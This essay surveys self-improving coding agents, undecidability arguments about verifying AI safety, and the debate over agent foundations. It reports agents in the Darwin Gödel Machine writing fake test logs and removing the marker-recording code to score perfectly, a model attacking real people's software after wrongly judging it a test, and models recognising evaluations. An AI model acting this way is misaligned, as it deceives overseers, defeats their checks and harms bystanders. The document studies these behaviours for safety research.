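Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes a more modest use of proof. A system may inspect and modify itself, but each modification must come with a proof that certain properties of the system still hold. Progress in verification tools and language models has made this more practical. Someone might be able to prove that a new version never deletes files outside its own folder without being able to prove that it is better. If an unchanging checker examines each proof as it arrives, nobody has to trust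 future proofs in advance. The checker is then the fixed level, and the guarantee covers only the properties that someone has written down.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Another solution is to test whether a change works instead of requiring proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a small Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite the program but not the model.

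The system keeps an archive of the agents it has produced. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the records of its performance on a benchmark, proposes an improvement, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on up to 200 if it does well. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

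After 80 rounds, the agents had gained more precise editing tools and had begun making several attempts at a task, then using a language model to choose the best. The table compares the first agent with the best one the system produced. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
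|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the language model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, for the agent that evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, for the agent that evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

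The improvements carried over to other language models and, less strongly, to the other benchmark, so they weren't specific to one test. When Zhang and colleagues used the first agent to write every modification, progress soon slowed. Without the archive, one bad change made later progress harder. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

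The Polyglot scores also show that testing can overstate how good a selected agent is. The first agent did equally well on the 50 tasks and on the whole benchmark, but the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks and 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Such a drop is expected when a system picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the winner is usually partly lucky. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this effect as one form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

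One run of the system on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The system could not change the benchmark or its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. It also relied on the assumption that agents that are better at coding are also better at modifying themselves, which is reasonable here because self-modification is a coding task.

### How the system cheated

Sakana AI developed the Darwin Gödel Machine with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. The company's account of the system, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, reports that an agent sometimes wrote a fake log of running and passing a set of tests it had never run. The log became part of the text the agent worked from, so the agent later treated its changes as having passed. It was then judging its own modifications by a false record of its past actions.

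Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to fix this problem. An agent's program added special markers whenever the agent used a tool, so if the language model wrote the markers itself, it was imitating a tool without using it. A scoring function checked for such imitations and scored each agent from 0 to 2.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by honest means, including a filter that removed made-up results. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers. The scoring function then had nothing to detect, though the language model could still invent results.

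Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring function from the agents while they modified themselves, and found that the agents cheated more often when they could see it. Secrecy thus helped the evaluator, as it helps antivirus companies. A record of every change also helped, because it let people notice what the agent had done.

The cheating agent resembles a malware writer who varies a program until the scanner misses it. The system keeps whatever scores well, and interfering with the measurement was the quickest way to do that. The agent doesn't predict its score and then do the opposite, so its cheating can be explained without a theorem about self-reference. It only had to be able to change how it was measured.

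### Systems that change more of themselves

Later systems differ mainly in how much they leave fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several. Gödel Agent changes its own code while running. Live-SWE-Agent writes new tools for itself while working on a software problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by the performance of its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants, because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants.

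The 2026 Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, which improved its performance in several fields, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Other work extends automation to training the language models. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* lists a 2024 project in which a language model invented and wrote a new algorithm for training language models on human preferences.

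The Gödel machine inspired these systems, but none of them proves that a change is beneficial before making it. They test changes by experiment instead.

### What testing leaves unsolved

Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle in one sense. The Darwin Gödel Machine only has to record how many tasks its successors complete, which Löb's theorem doesn't limit. It never has to show that everything they conclude will be true. People do much the same when they hire an assistant or update their software. On the rarity view, this settles the matter, since the failures so far have come from noise and badly protected measurements, not Löb's theorem.

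But A wanted to know whether B would be safe in situations A couldn't foresee, and a test covers only the situations someone thought to include. If a new agent does nothing harmful in 200 independent tests, the true rate of harmful behaviour could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million such tests. These figures also assume that the tests resemble the situations the agent will meet later and that the agent behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

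Small risks also add up over many changes. Suppose each modification has a 1% chance of damaging something that the tests don't cover. After 80 modifications, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is about 45%. After 1,000, it is less than one in 20,000. Proofs that each change preserves some property wouldn't weaken in this way, which is the main attraction of the theoretical approach, but they would only be as good as the definition of the property.

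How much this matters depends on whether mistakes can be undone. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in an isolated environment and could always go back to an earlier agent in the archive. Under those conditions, even a high rate of bad changes only wastes time. Mistakes can't be undone as easily when an agent controls a power grid or can prevent people from restoring its earlier version.

Testing also needs something outside the system to judge each change, and less remains fixed as systems become able to edit more of themselves. If a system may replace its own benchmark, it has to decide whether the new one is at least as good as the old one. It can compare their results on agents it already has, but the new benchmark is meant for agents that the old one can't evaluate. This is the same problem A had with B, but without proof to make it precise. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem, but the system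 then keeps optimising against the benchmark's flaws. The agent that removed the markers needed only two changes to find such a flaw.

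## Impossibility theorems about AI systems

Tests cover only the situations someone thought to include, so researchers have asked whether any method could show that an AI system is safe in all situations. Several papers argue that none can, because a method that recognised every safe system would also solve the halting problem. The theorems are largely sound, but the fact that no procedure works for all programs does not by itself justify a conclusion about the systems people build.

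### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that humans could not control an AI far more intelligent than themselves. The paper drew wide press attention when a journal published it in 2021. The argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on data D about the state of the world, and acts on the result.
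2. To contain it, a control program must stop R whenever R would harm humans, and let R run otherwise.
3. The control program therefore needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always returns the right answer.
4. By Rice's theorem, no such procedure exists.
5. A superintelligence can run any program, including those that a given procedure gets wrong, so nobody can contain it.

Step 2 sets a demanding standard, because a control program that stops everything prevents all harm but doesn't count as containment. Alfonseca and colleagues object that complete isolation would give up the benefits of a superintelligence. But the theorem doesn't rule out a control program that accepts false alarms, as virus detectors do, and lets through only what it can show to be harmless.

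CSER rejects step 5 because a machine that can run any program doesn't have to run arbitrary ones. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose which procedures to follow for reasons, and we don't call them unpredictable in principle. Developers could also build an AI that never runs arbitrary subroutines. More generally, CSER argues that engineers check particular programs, just as mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

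Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to the busy beaver problem. They reason that since about 40 five-state Turing machines were still unresolved in 2016, a superintelligence with vastly more states must be harder to inspect. Researchers have since settled all the five-state machines. The number of states is also a poor guide to how hard a machine is to predict, since a program with a million states that prints a fixed text and stops is easy to predict.

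### Agents that can run code

An interpreter is an exception to CSER's point about particular programs. It is a single program that runs other programs, and no procedure can determine for every input whether it will do harm.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that today's AI agents resemble interpreters in this respect. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, but an agent connects the model to a computer that can run any program. They describe a "relay" agent that runs a program p on the user's input and, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program q. If p is an interpreter, no algorithm can determine for every input whether the agent will run q, even though the agent itself is fixed.

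A cautious checker can still refuse this agent without knowing whether p will stop, because the relay's code visibly contains an instruction to run q. But the checker will then raise a false alarm about inputs on which p runs forever.

An agent can hide its intentions better than the relay does. Franco and Gershenson also construct a contrary agent for any predictor that always answers either "safe" or "unsafe". Like Cohen's contradictory virus, this agent needs a copy of the predictor and enough time to run it.

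### Models that always stop

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) assumes we already have a judge, a program that takes a model's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. It concludes that even then, no verifier can determine for every model whether the judge would accept all its outputs, because a model could run the verifier on itself and do the opposite of what the verifier predicted.

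Melo and colleagues propose building the guarantee into the model, since checking an arbitrary model afterwards may be impossible. If a few components provably have some property, developers can construct infinitely many models with that property by combining the components in ways that preserve it.

The first property they recommend is halting. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always stops. A language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time might never produce the token that ends its answer, but developers can cut it off after a set number of tokens. If the input also has a fixed length of L bits, a checker can try all 2ᴸ inputs and pass each output to the judge, so it is decidable whether the model ever gives an unacceptable answer.

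A decidable question may still be hopeless to answer in practice. A 100-character message at 8 bits per character has 800 bits, so there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible messages. Each run of the model is short, but no computer could ever try them all. A proof that covers many inputs at once might settle the question, but the decidability theorem doesn't provide one.

Melo and colleagues claim that halting makes other properties decidable too. This is true only if the inputs are also limited. Consider a program that reads a number n, runs another program e for n steps, and produces a harmful output only if e has stopped by then. It halts on every input, but it produces a harmful output for some n exactly when e eventually stops. A similar problem arises with transformer encoders, which are neural networks that read a whole text and produce a result. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024)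 shows that for some classes of these networks, no algorithm can always tell whether any text would make the network accept. Limiting the length of the text makes the question decidable, but still computationally hard.

Agents reintroduce the problem by calling a model in a loop. Each call may stop while the loop runs forever, and Franco and Gershenson prove that safety stays undecidable for such agents in general. The judge may also approve each output separately and miss a harmful plan spread over several. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the whole run after a set number of steps, which restores decidability but limits what the agent can do.

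Franco and Gershenson find that when memory, values and running time are bounded, safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems. Checking only the next few steps takes much less computation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a randomized verifier can do this efficiently for a chosen number of interactions, but the guarantee does not cover later ones.

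| Question | Can one algorithm always answer it? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Will a given program do harm on a given input? | No | |
| Will a fixed agent that contains an interpreter do harm on a given input? | No | |
| Will a fixed network with inputs of L bits ever give a bad output? | Yes | Up to 2ᴸ runs |
| Will a given program do harm within T steps? | Yes | About T steps in the worst case |

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues, in reply to the halting proposal, that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations, even though we can check any one finite system exhaustively. This is correct, but developers usually need a guarantee only for the configuration they are about to use. The result matters more to someone who wants to certify a design once and then run it on ever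 larger machines.

### From undecidable to uncontrollable

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, reach a much stronger conclusion: misalignment is inevitable, and full control of AI agents is impossible. The proof is in *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*:

1. An agent converges if its outputs eventually become stable.
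2. For any program M, we can build an agent that simulates M, keeps changing its outputs while M runs, and settles on a constant output if M stops.
3. A procedure that could tell whether any given agent converges would therefore solve the halting problem, so there isn't one.
4. By extension, nobody can determine whether "any LLM AI agent", meaning any agent built on a large language model, converges.
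5. Steering an agent's behaviour is impossible for the same reason.

Step 3 is correct, but step 4 doesn't follow from it. The agent in step 2 is hard to predict because someone built it to simulate M. By the same reasoning, nobody could predict any computer game, since a programmer can write a game that simulates M.

The theorem poses no obstacle for the agents in the paper's experiment. Each comment had at most 512 tokens, each agent remembered ten comments, and each debate ended after 50 comments or 45 minutes, whichever came first. Because every debate ends, we can run it to find out whether the opinions settle down.

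Step 5 treats prediction and control as the same thing. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that runs the judge on every output and replaces each failing output with a harmless one that passes. The filtered system always satisfies the judge, even if nobody can predict what the model inside will produce. Similarly, a counter can stop a loop without determining whether the loop would have ended by itself.

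The supplement's second argument is that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently expressive system will meet true statements it can't prove, so it must fall back on heuristics, with unpredictable results. But a system that searches for a proof for an hour and then returns "I don't know" doesn't have to guess.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard misalignment as unavoidable, so they propose managing it with a variety of AI agents that have different goals and keep one another in check. They ran ten ethical debates with 1,029 comments in total. Commercial models such as ChatGPT debated a human provocateur, while openly available models debated two other open models instructed to be subversive. The open models changed their opinions often and the commercial ones rarely. The paper treats the open models' greater variety as resilience, but the experiment measured what the models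 wrote, so it doesn't show that variety prevents harm.

The supplement also argues that the chance of all the agents behaving harmfully falls exponentially as their number grows, if their goals are independent. If each of five agents has a 10% chance of behaving harmfully, the chance that all five do is one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is 41%. The smaller figure matters only if a single well-behaved agent can stop all the others. Models trained on much the same text are also unlikely to have independent goals.

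King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* presented the paper to the public as showing that a sufficiently powerful AI will inevitably explore unplanned behaviours. The proof shows only that no single procedure can sort all possible agents into those that converge and those that don't, though the broader claim may still be true.

### Whether language models must hallucinate

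A similar dispute concerns hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) assume that every possible question has exactly one correct answer. They count a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

The proof is a diagonal argument. It lists all the models in some class, at every stage of training, and defines f so that the correct answer to question n differs from model n's answer. In a stronger version, the correct answer differs from the answers of all of the first n models, so model 5 is wrong on question 5 and every later question.

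The proof uses the same method as Legg's contrary sequences and has the same weakness. It makes the truth depend on what the models answer, whereas the correct answer to "Is a shark a fish or a mammal?" is the same whatever they answer. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so its limits carry over. But the proof only shows that for any such list of models there could be a set of facts that every model gets partly wrong, not that the facts people ask about are of this kind.

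Xu and colleagues also give examples that don't depend on a hostile f. One is the task of listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are more than 10¹⁵ strings, so no existing model could write them all out, although a model that declines the task makes no false statement. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't cover models that consult databases or other tools. Their work also doesn't explain errors on questions within a model's abilities, and these errors probably include most of the invented facts that users complain about.

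Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal result and strengthen it by showing that there is a single set of correct answers for which every possible model fails on infinitely many questions. They also prove that when questions arrive at random with fixed probabilities, a suitable training method can make the probability of a wrong answer as small as we like, given enough correctly answered examples of the questions people will ask.

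Both results can be true because infinitely many cases can have a tiny total probability. If we toss a coin until it lands heads, infinitely many outcomes begin with 20 or more tails, but together they happen less than once in a million attempts. Xu and colleagues count the questions that a model gets wrong, while Suzuki and colleagues measure how often someone asks one. That frequency matters more to most users, unless they are deliberately searching for the model's mistakes. Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee assumes that users' questions follow the same probabilities as the training examples, and a hostile user's questions won't.

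The proof also offers little practical reassurance. The training method is a "rote memorizer", which stores every example and returns an empty answer to any question it hasn't seen. Its guarantee requires enough examples to cover nearly all the short texts that people might enter, and 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ texts of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case unless it makes assumptions about the questions and answers. Real models need far less data because language and facts have patterns, which neither theorem takes into account.

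Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucination causes trouble in practice, we should blame the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. This seems right, but it doesn't mean the trouble is easy to fix. Xu and colleagues mention a separate result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who derived a minimum rate of hallucination for models that are well calibrated as predictors of text, even if the training data contain no errors. Such a result is more relevant to everyday use because it concerns how often models hallucinate.

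### What a checker can still guarantee

The theorems do rule out a checker that returns the right verdict on every program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this to a gatekeeper that decides whether programs written by an AI assistant may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for approving programs and another for refusing them, and each decision needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

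Suppose a program must never perform some forbidden action. If it does, a record of the run up to that action is evidence of the violation. But no rulebook can supply evidence of safety for every safe program. Any n-bit rulebook that never approves an unsafe program fails to approve some safe program of about n bits. Longer rulebooks can cover more programs, but never all of them.

If the rule is instead that a program must eventually answer every request, neither rulebook can be complete. A program that has answered every request so far may fail on the next one, and a program that hasn't answered yet may just be slow.

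Pérez-Acle also tested the theory on 2.2 million random programs and on programs that consult the gatekeeper and defy it, and found the obstacle "adversarial rather than typical". This favours the view that such obstacles are rare, but an AI assistant doesn't write random programs, and one trying to get something past the gatekeeper would look for the exceptions.

A gatekeeper only needs a checkable rule that approves every program it must approve and refuses every program it must refuse. It may decide the remaining cases either way. A company could, for example, approve only programs in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of passes. This would exclude many harmless programs, but the assistant could usually rewrite them to comply.

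Alfonseca and colleagues disagree with their critics mainly about whether this is enough for advanced AI. They argue that formal verification works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that an AI that helps with epidemics or climate change can't be restricted in this way. CSER points out that researchers have verified a complete operating system and that programmers can write code to be easier to verify. The two positions are compatible if the restrictions apply to what an AI system may do and not to how it thinks. For example, an unrestricted model could propose a treatment for a disease while a simple, verified program controls which laboratory equipment the model may operate.

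Such a design has to cover the whole system, because Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For instance, one agent might only write programs to a shared folder while another only runs what it finds there.

The filter of Melo and colleagues also depends entirely on its judge. A judge that rejects commands to delete files outside a certain folder is easy to write. But judging whether a proposed treatment will harm patients takes medical knowledge that perhaps nobody has yet, and would be just as hard if the halting problem were solvable.

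## Whether building and aligning AI needs a theory of embedded agency

No theory could give us a checker that is right about every program, but developers only have to judge the systems they build. Some researchers think developers can't do even that well until someone explains how an agent should reason and act when it is part of the world it models. These researchers call their field agent foundations. Much of it grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its results include reflective oracles, logical induction and the tiling theorems.

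The case that AI developers need such a theory has four premises:

1. Capable learning systems often have to reason about themselves, or about others who are reasoning about them.
2. They fail in these situations in ways that matter.
3. More computing power and more training don't remove the failures.
4. A formal theory would let developers foresee or prevent them.

Proponents rarely set out the argument this way. Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) that he and his colleagues spent over 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for MIRI's research. They fell back on a simple argument that we may be unable to correct an advanced AI once it is powerful enough, that people without a satisfying account of how it should reason will make mistakes in designing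 it, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic.

This simple version doesn't involve self-reference, which comes in only because the standard theories of rational agents, such as AIXI, leave it out. Someone who thinks contrary programs are rare could therefore still accept the simple version, though they would have less reason to look for the dangerous mistakes in this gap in the theories.

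### What "need" could mean

A theory might be necessary for building a capable system, or only for knowing whether to trust one. Developers have built capable systems while most of Emmy's problems remain open. They have trained agents that work on long tasks by themselves, and Anthropic's Claude helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. Evolution also produced human brains without a theory of embedded agency, as Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge.

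Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who now argues for more work on agent foundations, agrees. In the discussion of his essay *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), he writes that AI has come much closer to human-level generality and that "we haven't learned any fundamentally new things about intelligence in the process".

MIRI once had a more ambitious goal. In the same discussion, Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory influenced the field, recalls that around 2013 MIRI planned to build a self-improving AI itself with a small team. According to Ngo, the first step was to solve agent foundations. The participants disagree about how long MIRI kept to this plan.

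The claim about trust is harder to test. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* calls for agents that behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers". It argues that foundational research now will make aligned systems easier to develop later. This is a weaker claim than saying they can't be developed without it.

People also mean different things by a theory. Some theories have to run inside the system, as logical induction would if an agent used its prices as beliefs. Others only explain why a system works. The one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. Claude Shannon's proof didn't change the cipher, but it let people say exactly which shortcuts, such as using a key twice, would break it.

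Demski and Garrabrant want an explanatory theory. They say they are certainly not imagining future AI systems written in formal logic, so complaints that logical inductors are hopelessly slow don't address their main point. But an explanatory theory has to fit the systems people build, which are neural networks that nobody designed with the theory in mind.

### How often the situations arise, and what goes wrong

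Capable systems often have to reason about others who are reasoning about them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that developers now typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the text in which it plans them. The monitored agent can reason about its monitor, and the two may be copies of the same model. Developers set up this mutual prediction on purpose, and it will become more common as they deploy more agents.

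The theorems, however, concern a stricter kind of self-reference, in which agents know their own source code, search for proofs about it, or consult an oracle. A language model reasoning about whether a monitor will notice something does none of these. One of the main points in dispute is whether we can learn much about these looser cases from the strict ones, and counting the looser cases doesn't settle it.

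It is also unclear which failures the theory is supposed to prevent. Demski and Garrabrant don't tie each research problem to a specific danger. They worry that developers with the wrong basic concepts of agency will build powerful systems without understanding them, and they doubt that the confusion will clear up by itself as the systems improve. They don't expect a real system to cause trouble by being "bad at counterfactuals", as an agent that took the $5 would be. They say they haven't tried to argue for their worry in detail, and they present the subject mainly as an intellectual puzzle.

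Soares, replying to Dewey, gives an example of how an early confusion can do lasting harm. In the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that lose track of where a text ends have been a major source of security holes ever since. The designers could have made a better choice without foreseeing a catastrophe if they had had a clearer idea of what a text is.

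But Soares also says that a seriously flawed advanced AI would most likely not work, and that the next most likely result is misalignment so obvious that nobody would deploy it. The remaining flaws are those that leave a system appearing to work. His examples include a system whose goal matches the intended one only while it is weak, and one that gains by misleading its programmers. People can describe and study these dangers without solving the five-and-ten problem.

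An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether a failure is of the relevant kind. During a hacking test by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated as part of the test. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

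Alexei never has to ask whether someone has built his world as a test, so this looks like one of Emmy's problems. Yet the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it told the researchers that attacking would harm real people. It could reach the right answer about its situation but didn't act on it, so a better theory of how to locate oneself in the world might not have helped.

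### Whether more training removes the failures

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) explains why greater capability might make things worse. Suppose people label an AI's actions as good or bad and train it to do the good ones. It may learn to do whatever looks good to the labellers, or it may learn a goal that fits the labels during training but departs from them elsewhere. Either system seems fine until it optimises hard. In a story that illustrates the problem, planners rewarded a Soviet factory for the number of nails it made, and it produced tiny, useless ones. When they switched to rewarding weight, it produced lumps of steel.

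This argument is relevant here, although it doesn't involve self-reference, because people usually hope to catch such systems by testing, and a system that can reason about the test may defeat it. Demski and Garrabrant describe how training could produce a system that does well only in order to be kept, while it looks for signs that training is over. Developers could respond by repeatedly faking the end of training. But training mostly improves average performance, and such a system needs to make only one error, which it can save for the moment when it would do the most damage. The developers also can't ask it to be especially careful at critical moments, because their method relies on the system not knowing which moments are critical.

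They also use the busy beaver problem to show how little a program's past good behavior proves about its future behavior. Suppose a program must print 1 forever, a single 0 would be a disaster, and nobody can read the code, so people can only watch the output. The longest that a program of a given length can run before printing its first 0 grows faster than any computable function of that length. Someone who watched the five-state busy beaver champion run for 47 million steps would be wrong to conclude that it runs forever.

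Demski and Garrabrant add that the average delay also grows faster than any computable function, even if only one program of each length is bad. In that case, the bad program accounts for nearly the whole average, and at 100 bits the chance of picking it at random is less than one in 10³⁰. As with density, how worrying this is depends on how the cases are chosen. The argument is convincing only if training tends to find systems that behave well until it matters. This is a reasonable fear, because training searches for high scores, and such systems would get them.

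Dewey thought in 2017 that training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of looked more promising than MIRI's research. A disastrous plan would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. Paul Christiano, whose work Dewey relied on, argued that the system wouldn't have to copy human judgement perfectly. In his view, even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want to be killed, and a system that was roughly right would ask its users what to do and not manipulate them.

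*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned across several measures, although the improvement hasn't kept pace with the rising stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) argues that some earlier worries don't apply to language models, and that the problem now looks easier than it did five years ago. But it estimates that only 10% to 20% of the work is done, and expects the work to be unfinished when AI surpasses humans.

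This evidence is weakened by the fact that most measures of alignment are tests, which a model may recognize as tests. In the AI Security Institute's trials, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

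Anthropic's own figures support this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes them from the company's published assessment of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examined records of its behaviour in tests, and a judge scored whether the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10, which counted as a yes, in 43% of its records, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

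So a good test result now has at least two explanations, that the model is well aligned or that it recognised the test. A model could also recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway, in which case the awareness does no harm. More tests of the same kind can't separate these possibilities, and making models larger won't help, because this awareness has so far grown with capability. A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide either, since Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications for its attacks.

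### What a theory would add

Wentworth answers that the right mathematical definition can survive pressure that a rough one can't. For example, designers who worry that a device leaks its secrets by radio might make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the secrets. A clever eavesdropper could still extract them with more advanced statistics, because correlation detects only some relationships. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks the secret's square, the correlation is zero, but anyone who picks up a 0 knows the secret.

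If the designers instead make the mutual information between the signal and the secret zero, the two are statistically independent, and no eavesdropper, however clever, can learn anything about the secret from the signal. Wentworth calls such a definition the "True Name" of a concept, and hopes to find one for optimisation, for goals, and for being embedded in a world. With these, developers could look inside a trained system and check whether it is pursuing a goal they didn't intend.

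He accepts that people sometimes succeed without the right definition. Markets and reputations led manufacturers to make good nails before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. But people repeatedly got markets and ciphers badly wrong, and he thinks a mistake with a powerful AI could stay hidden until it was too late.

Information theory is an unusually good case, though. Dewey knew of no case in which a complete description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but he could report only that two accomplished researchers found it inspiring. Soares replied that probability theory had been useful in machine learning, and that a good theory of reasoning under limited computation might be useful in the same way.

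Dewey also counted it against MIRI that few AI researchers supported its work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review some of the papers. Their reviews and the opinions of Open Philanthropy's advisers suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. The low support is weak evidence, as he partly concedes, because he believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was very good philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up.

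Dewey gave a 20% chance that the research would significantly help developers build aligned AI if it matured while little other alignment work was done. Allowing for other approaches, he put the chance at about 10%.

Some sceptics doubt that a theory of the required kind exists, as Ngo did in 2018. He compared intelligence with evolutionary fitness, which biologists use all the time but can't express in a simple equation, because it depends on everything about an organism and its surroundings. He suggested that people who expect a neat theory of rationality are treating intelligence as if it were more like momentum. In the discussion of his 2026 essay, another sceptic said much the same and expected any neat theory to depend on absurd simplifications. Someone replied that physics looked equally messy before Newton, as did life before Darwin.

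That list contains only subjects where somebody found the theory, so we can't use it to estimate how often a messy subject turns out to be simple underneath. A more useful comparison in the same discussion is the steam engine, which came over a century before thermodynamics. Another participant objected that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat. If AI is similar, the useful theory will probably come from people who experiment on trained models and reason about them at the same time, and it may not look much like the results about provability.

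Alex Altair's *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025) raises a related difficulty, which is that the field has no agreed way to tell when it has succeeded. A scientific theory has to fit observations and a piece of mathematics only has to follow from its axioms, but agent foundations is neither. Wentworth proposes testing a definition by showing, both by proof and by experiment, that whatever meets it has the properties we intuitively expect, but no definition of an embedded agent has passed that test.

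Even some contributors make modest claims for the field. One, whom the paper on Löbian cooperation credits with its main result, replied to Ngo that the field has little connection to the AIs companies are now developing, and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy".

The work on self-fulfilling predictions may come closest to a practical success, because developers can choose a training method that treats the outcome as fixed. But that work required only ordinary calculus and a few simple models, not a general theory of agents.

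Ngo changed his mind for a different reason. In 2026 he calls agent foundations the only branch of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific progress, and the only one he thinks is reliably good to promote. His main complaint about the other branches is their side effects. A second essay, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), describes how supposedly practical alignment work helped the leading companies advance AI capabilities. These side effects are a reason to prefer theory even if theory never prevents a failure, but only if a good theory wouldn't also speed up capabilities. Commenters doubted that it wouldn't, since the mathematics of rational choice arguably gave AI researchers the concept of reward, and Ngo admits that he still has to explain why agent foundations would be different.

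### What each side expects to see

The disagreement should show up as AI systems improve. On the engineering view, ordinary training, testing and monitoring will be enough, while on the theory view they will stop being enough at some level of capability. This dispute differs slightly from the one between the rarity view and the routine view, because someone can think prediction feedback is everywhere and still expect engineers to cope with it by randomising, keeping predictions secret or limiting what a system may do.

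| Question | Engineering view | Theory view | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers build highly capable agents without the theory? | Yes | Yes, if the theory is needed only for trust | They have built them |
| Do more capable models score better on alignment tests? | Yes | Yes, whether or not they are safer | Yes, on several measures |
| Do tests stay informative? | Yes, or other methods replace them | Less and less | Models recognise tests more often, and researchers can partly detect this |
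| When do serious failures appear? | Early enough to fix | Some appear too late | Several early ones |
| Does the theory find practical uses? | Rarely | Yes, once it matures | Hardly any |

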